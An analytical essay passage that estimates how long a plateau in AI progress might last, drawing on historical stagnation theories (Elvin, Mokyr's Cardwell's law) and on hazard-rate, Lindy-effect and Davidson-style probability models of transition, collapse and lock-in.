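The historian Mark Elvin proposed the "high-level equilibrium trap" to explain why imperial China didn't industrialize despite its large markets and considerable scientific knowledge. *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, a critical essay on his work, sets out the argument in steps.

The amount of land and the available farming techniques are fixed. Farmers gradually find better ways to combine these techniques, such as using more fertilizer or labour on each field. Each improvement produces more food, and the population grows until people need all of it to survive. Eventually farmers find the best combination, and farming is as productive as it can be without modern science, but nothing is left over to pay for research or machinery.

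Elvin described other obstacles. Labour was so cheap that machines saved little money. Merchants could buy cloth from huge numbers of peasant households, so they had no need to learn how people made it or how to make it better. Traditional boats were so efficient that even in the early twentieth century they carried most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes.

The boats show how Hansen and Prescott's model could fail. If railways improve only after people build and run them, a good enough system of boats can keep the first railway from being built, and so prevent all the later improvements. AI developers with few customers could face the same obstacle. But a temporary disadvantage doesn't always stop a technology. A railway opened between Manchester and Liverpool in the 1830s, and people kept using it and improving railways even though canals remained cheaper on that route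 for another half-century.

The essay's main objection is that Elvin's basic argument assumes techniques are fixed when it should explain why they stayed fixed. Farming with fixed techniques does reach a limit, but a new seed or a cheap pump would raise that limit, and being close to it doesn't prevent anyone from inventing one.

China probably also had money to invest. Kang Chao argued that a population could use up the whole harvest only if everyone received an equal share, which no society has achieved. Victor Lippit estimated that about 30 percent of rural output was surplus to people's needs, and that landlords, moneylenders and the state took most of that surplus. This leaves the question of why they didn't invest it in better technology.

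Income figures also suggest that Chinese farming still had room to grow, at least until about 1800. *From Divergence to Convergence* (Brandt, Ma and Rawski, 2013) finds no sign that income per person fell while China's population tripled in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Elvin's argument therefore better explains why a transition might be delayed than why it could never happen. An AI plateau would work like his trap only if existing methods were good enough to leave little demand for better AI, and nobody would pay for research that might take decades to produce a return.

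### Cardwell's law

Cardwell's law, named after the British historian Donald Cardwell, is the observation that no society stays technologically creative for long. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has given the fullest explanation of why this might be true. He argues that new technology usually makes some people worse off, and that they can use politics to stop it even when it succeeds in the market.

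Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, describes three ways a society can decide whether to adopt a technology: leave the choice to the market, give it to an authority such as a court or ministry, or put it to a vote. People who expect to lose under one method try to have the decision made by another. Hardly anyone fought over the change from dot-matrix to ink-jet printers. But when people fear that a technology threatens their health or safety, as they do with AI, officials and courts usually get involved, which gives opponents more chances to block it.

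*Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (Mokyr 1994) uses a computer to simulate this struggle over time with urn models, which are random processes in which the result of each draw can change the odds of the next. Institutions in the simulation also adapt. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ends up at what Mokyr calls an "absorbing barrier" of technological stagnation.

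Competing economies, however, can avoid stagnation as a group even if each would eventually stagnate by itself, because one can adopt what another has rejected. As a rough illustration, suppose each country is creative a tenth of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is creative at any given moment is 65 percent with ten countries and 96 percent with 30.

Economic leadership in Europe passed from the Italian city states to Portugal and Spain, then to the Low Countries and finally to Britain, which fits the law. But a country can lose the lead while it is still inventing, because another improves faster.

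China's history also seems to fit, since the country was far more inventive under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279, than in the seventeenth century. Mokyr and Voth describe another explanation, by the economist Justin Lin. When inventions came from practical experience, a country with many farmers and craftsmen had an advantage, but this advantage shrank once progress depended more on experiments and theory. If Lin is right, China could have fallen behind even without powerful opponents of technology.

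Mokyr's own work gives reasons not to treat the law as strict. Politics can help a new technology as well as stop it. Before the Revolution, the French government tried to persuade manufacturers to adopt British techniques. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr writes that economic history has "no necessary or sufficient conditions for anything." The absorbing barrier is a result of the simulation, and historians have not observed any isolated society for long enough to know that it would never become creative again.

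### Why one escape proves little

Britain's industrial revolution is the only independent one on record. Even if it was typical, it is very weak evidence of how long to expect stagnation to last. About 12,000 years passed between the first farming and the Industrial Revolution. If the chance of industrializing was the same every year, a single wait of that length is consistent, at the 95 percent level, with an average wait anywhere from about 3,300 to 470,000 years. A single case also can't show whether the chance was constant or, as Galor and Weil believe, rising all along.

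Chance may have played a large part in which economies industrialized. Mokyr and Voth describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti in which new industries need large investments, and people avoid them until they are rich enough to spread their risks. A few lucky early projects can make people rich enough to keep investing. One economy may therefore industrialize while an identical one never does. Mokyr and Voth doubt that the model fits Britain well, since most early factories were small, but they accept that the first country to industrialize may simply have been lucky.

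Geography may have been part of that luck. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that England escaped stagnation because its American colonies supplied land, raw materials and slave labour. Galor and Weil also suggest that food from the Americas and emigration there may have given Europe time to escape. *England's Divergence from China's Yangzi Delta* disputes Pomeranz's argument and looks for the cause in England's domestic economy. If Pomeranz is right, Europe might have stagnated for much longer without the Americas.

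Another problem with learning from this case is that anyone who asks why the world industrialized must live in a world that did. Suppose one theory implies that 990 of a thousand planets like Earth eventually industrialize, and another implies that only ten do. Under both theories, everyone who looks back on an industrial revolution sees that stagnation ended, so the fact that it ended on Earth can't show which theory is right.

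Some critics of the Doomsday Argument would object that the first theory predicts many more such observers, so being one of them is evidence for it. People can also ask about stagnation while still in it, as Malthus did in 1798. Stagnation was then beginning to end, but he concluded that it was permanent.

Mokyr (1997), in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, warns that historical analogies are especially dangerous in technology, where change is unpredictable and cumulative. An analogy with AI is harder still because a plateau world would differ in important ways from the world before 1800. Its universities and its records of what earlier researchers had tried would make new discoveries more likely than they were in a village of illiterate farmers, provided that people were still looking for them.

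Europe before 1800 contained many rival states, and machine production there was an unintended result of their conflicts, according to an article on History News Network. If one ruler turned an inventor away, the inventor could try another. A plateau world united under one authority would have no rival states. If opponents of AI gained control of that authority, they could stop AI everywhere at once, and Mokyr's simulation of a single economy would be a better guide than the history of Europe.

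A united world would also have no outsiders to supply new technology. When its own technology stopped advancing, China could still get railways and modern machinery from abroad. A world authority that had stopped AI research could get a new discovery only from its own citizens.

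## How likely a plateau is to last, under different assumptions

How long an AI plateau would probably last depends on its hazard rate, which is the chance per year that it ends, and on whether that rate changes as the plateau continues. Nobody can measure the hazard rate of a plateau that hasn't happened, but we can work out what different assumptions about it imply.

### If the hazard rate never changes

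If a plateau has the same chance h of ending every year, the chance that it lasts t years is

(1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.23% | 79% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |

A plateau has an even chance of lasting 300 years if its chance of ending each year is about 0.23 percent, roughly half the yearly risk that Arbesman found for ancient empires. This is equivalent to a 7 percent chance of ending in each 30-year generation.

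### If nobody knows the hazard rate

The longer a plateau lasts, the less likely it is to have a high hazard rate, because a plateau with a high rate would probably have ended sooner. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works out how much people can learn from this. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to continue for a long time.

Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum, K. Averaged over all these possible rates, the chance of lasting t years is

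S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, e^(−Kt) is close to zero, so S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). A plateau that has already lasted T years therefore has roughly this chance of lasting another t:

S(T + t) / S(T) ≈ T / (T + t)

A plateau of any age has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so one that is 300 years old has a 50 percent chance of lasting 300 more years. For one that is 50 years old, the chance is 50/(50 + 300), or 14 percent.

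The plateau does not become more stable as it ages. Its true hazard rate stays the same, and only people's estimate of it falls.

The result also depends on which rates people thought possible at the start. If they were sure the rate was at most 1 percent, a 50-year-old plateau would have a 35 percent chance of lasting another 300 years. If they were sure it was at least 0.5 percent, but thought it could be very high, the chance would be only about 3 percent.

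### When the rule is reasonable

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, reached the same rule by treating the present as a random moment, as in the estimate for industrial civilization. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott also applied the rule to the 44 plays running on Broadway when the 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the ranges the rule gave with 95 percent confidence.

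In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) points out that the rule's ranges are so wide that almost any guess would succeed. For a 50-year-old plateau, the range would run from about 1.3 to 1,950 more years. The rule also gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

Caves concludes that the rule makes sense only when people know nothing about how long such things usually last. They know a great deal about human lifespans, so they should use that knowledge instead. Caves thinks human institutions have a typical timescale too, because their managers and supporters change about once a generation.

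If nobody knows why AI progress stopped, the plateau's age so far gives a reasonable first guess at how much longer it will last. If a particular government's ban caused the plateau, the lifespans of governments and policies are a better guide. If the cause is a limit on compute, the rate of algorithmic progress is more relevant than the plateau's age.

### If the hazard rate changes with age

The chance of a transition might rise as research accumulates, as in Galor and Weil's account of the Industrial Revolution, or fall as researchers retire or a ban becomes entrenched. Ord shows that a version of the rule still works if the hazard rate rises or falls as a power of the plateau's age and people don't know how high it is.

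| How the hazard rate changes | Chance that a 50-year-old plateau lasts 300 more years |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to age | 2% |
| Stays the same | 14% |
| Falls in proportion to the square root of age | 38% |

Even when the hazard rate rises in proportion to age, an older plateau can be expected to continue for longer than a younger one. Its survival suggests that its rate was low to begin with, and this outweighs the increase. The effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in old age.

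Ord also describes a mechanism that Nassim Taleb suggested, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low for the thing to survive. Public support for a ban might behave this way. If so, a ban that had lasted 50 years would have a 38 percent chance of lasting another 300, because its support would probably have drifted well above the level at which governments would repeal it.

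### Allowing for the difficulty of building AI

Under the rule T/(T + t), a young plateau is very unlikely to last many more years. A one-year-old plateau would have only a 9 percent chance of lasting ten more years, which seems far too low if the remaining problem is hard.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) corrected a similar fault in forecasts of AGI. It treated each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036.

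But Laplace's rule would also have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson instead chose a first-year chance, 1/N, by looking at how long other ambitious research projects had taken. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. Davidson usually set v to 1 and preferred an N of 300, though anything from 100 to 1,000 seemed plausible. With those central values, the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4 percent.

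The same method can be applied to a plateau by counting failed years from its start. With v at 1, a plateau that has lasted n years has this chance of lasting another t:

(N + n − 1) / (N + n − 1 + t)

| Chance of a transition in the first year | Chance that a 50-year-old plateau lasts 300 more years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% |

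If a transition was always going to be hard, 50 years without one is not surprising and hardly changes the estimate. The estimate then depends mainly on the chance of a transition assigned to the first year, which Davidson admits is highly subjective. Davidson's values describe a field starting from nothing in 1956. Researchers facing a technical limit now would start with far more capable systems, so their first-year chance might be higher. Davidson's values have little bearing on how long a ban would last, since the difficulty of building AI does not determine how soon a government repeals a law.

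Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. In one version, each 1 percent increase in the total work AI researchers had ever done counted as a trial. In another, trials depended on growth in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Davidson expected both total research and compute to grow quickly, so the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent in the first version and 15 percent in the second.

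The number of AI researchers and the compute used for the largest systems might not grow quickly during a plateau. If the number of researchers stayed constant, each year would add a smaller percentage to the total work done before, so the yearly chance of success would keep falling. If each increase in the compute used for the largest systems counts as a trial, there would be no new trials once that compute stopped growing.

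### Why a long plateau is more likely to be permanent

Some plateaus might be permanent and others temporary, with no visible difference between them at first. Suppose 5 percent are permanent and the other 95 percent have a 1 percent chance of ending each year. Out of 1,000 such plateaus, the numbers remaining would be:

| Years since the start | Permanent | Temporary but still going | Share that are permanent |
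|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 100 | 50 | 348 | 13% |
| 300 | 50 | 47 | 52% |
| 500 | 50 | 6 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

About 10 percent of the plateaus last at least 300 years, and about half of those are permanent. So people three centuries into a plateau would have good reason to suspect that it would never end, even though 95 percent of plateaus end.

If a plateau lasts 300 years, how strongly that suggests it is permanent depends on how long temporary plateaus usually last. If temporary plateaus have a 1 percent chance of ending each year, only one in 20 lasts 300 years, so lasting that long multiplies the odds of permanence by about 20. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, three-quarters last 300 years, so lasting that long raises a 5 percent chance of permanence to only about 7 percent.

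A plateau that has lasted a long time might also be a temporary one with a low chance of ending each year. Suppose that, of 1,000 plateaus, 50 are permanent, 800 have a 1 percent chance of ending each year, and 150 have a 0.1 percent chance. After 300 years, about 200 are left: 50 permanent ones, 39 from the 1 percent group and 111 from the 0.1 percent group. Only a quarter of the survivors are therefore permanent. The average yearly chance of ending has fallen from about 0.8 percent among the original plateaus to 0.25 percent among the survivors, although each plateau's own chance has stayed the same.

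Davidson's method also applies to the possibility that AGI can never be built. Someone in 1956 might have given that possibility a 20 percent chance, and assumed that if AGI could be built, the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, they should have raised the 20 percent only to 23 percent. It would take about 900 years of failure to reach 50 percent. A few decades without progress would therefore be weak evidence that transformative AI is impossible, at least for someone who always expected it to be difficult.

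### Transition or collapse

A plateau can also end in collapse, which shortens its expected life and may prevent a transition. If the yearly chance is 0.5 percent for a transition and 0.2 percent for a collapse, the chance of still being on the plateau after 300 years is

(1 − 0.005 − 0.002)^300 ≈ 12%

compared with 22 percent if collapse were impossible. The share of plateaus that end in a transition is 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent.

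The table keeps the chance of collapse at 0.2 percent a year and varies the chance of a transition.

| Yearly chance of a transition | Still on the plateau after 300 years | Transition by then | Collapse by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 81% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 63% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 20% | 40% |
| None | 55% | 0% | 45% |

Under these assumptions, even a ban that never failed would have only a 55 percent chance of preserving a plateau for 300 years. Making a transition less likely extends the plateau, but it also leaves more time for civilization to collapse. A society that wanted a very long plateau would have to prevent wars and other disasters as well as transformative AI.

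These figures count only the first exit, but survivors of a collapse might rebuild and return to the plateau. If survivors have an even chance of rebuilding after each collapse, the share of histories that eventually reach a transition rises from 71 to 83 percent. If that chance is 97 percent, the share rises to about 99 percent.

The calculation also treats the two risks as independent, which they might not be. The fall of a world authority could set off a collapse, or it could free a laboratory to build the AI that the authority had banned.

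### Whether unlimited time makes a transition certain

As long as civilization survives, a transition with a constant yearly chance will eventually happen, but it might not if that chance shrinks quickly enough, as Bostrom noted.

A plateau is certain to end if its future yearly chances of ending add up to a sum that grows without limit. If the sum stays below some finite total, the plateau might last forever. Three plateaus could therefore all be 50 years old, with a 1 percent chance of a transition this year and no risk of collapse, and still differ in whether they are certain to end, because their chances in later years could differ.

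| Future hazard rate | Still going at age 350 | At age 1,000 | At age 10,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 5% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| Halves whenever the age doubles | 38% | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Falls to a quarter whenever the age doubles | 65% | 62% | 61% | 61% |

When the rate halves with each doubling of age, the plateau is certain to end but may take thousands of years to do so. Davidson's version based on accumulated research would behave roughly this way if the number of researchers stayed constant. When the rate falls to a quarter with each doubling, the plateau will probably never end, even though a transition remains possible every year. If that plateau reached an age of 350 years, its chance of lasting forever would rise to 93 percent.

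These plateaus all have the same hazard rate at year 50, so people living then could not use it to tell them apart. They would have to know why the rate was falling and whether the cause would continue. A research community that shrank each generation might produce the fastest decline for a few centuries. But the plateau would be permanent only if the decline continued through every later change of government, culture and technology, and a single revival of interest in AI could reverse the decline.

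In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues use the same reasoning about unlimited time to predict eventual lock-in. A lock-in that included a firm ban on transformative AI would make a plateau permanent.

They consider the objection that a society might make itself immune to lock-in. They answer that if stable states are a realistic possibility now, a society in which such states had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilized itself to some degree. Likewise, a world that had permanently ruled out a transition to transformative AI would already be locked in to that extent.

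Both arguments can have true premises, because each describes what would happen if the other outcome did not come first. Suppose the yearly chances are the ones used earlier, 0.5 percent for a transition and 0.1 percent for lock-in, that lock-in always prevents a transition, and that there is no risk of collapse. After 300 years, a transition has happened in 70 percent of cases, lock-in has happened in 14 percent, and 16 percent could still go either way. The plateau lasts in 30 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent without lock-in, and nearly half of those lasting plateaus are already permanent.

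If the yearly chances stay constant, a world with unlimited time is certain to leave its present unsettled condition. How it is likely to leave depends on which exit is more likely each year.

### Forecasts of very late arrival

Most forecasters expect AGI this century. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a median 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. The experts' median was similar. The remaining 20 percent or so covers every later date and the possibility that AGI never arrives, and forecasters were not asked how to divide it.

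The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) describes an older survey in which experts named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Half named a year before 2061, and 90 percent named one within the next century. A few thought it would never happen. We can infer little from these dates about the chance of a very long delay, because an expert could answer 2060 and still believe there was a 10 percent chance of waiting 500 years.

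In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's. His 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10 percent chance of a longer wait.

A 10 percent chance of waiting more than a century for AI to transform the world is compatible with very different chances of waiting several centuries. If the chance of transformation were 1 percent a year after the first century, the chance of waiting more than 300 years would be about 1 percent. If a wait that had already lasted T years had a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years, the chance would be about 3 percent. If every wait of more than a century were permanent, the chance would be 10 percent.

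Forecasts of nearer dates also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*. Forecasters can learn from such revisions within a few years, but nobody has a record of forecasting technology three centuries ahead.

A more basic problem is that these forecasters made their predictions while AI was improving rapidly, and once a plateau began, they would lose much of their reason for expecting AGI soon. That evidence can make a large difference. Davidson's 2021 estimate, which deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at only 20 percent, while the median superforecaster in 2026 put it at 80 percent. If progress stopped, forecasters would have to rely more on how many years of trying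 had failed to produce AGI, as Davidson did, and on whatever had caused the stop.
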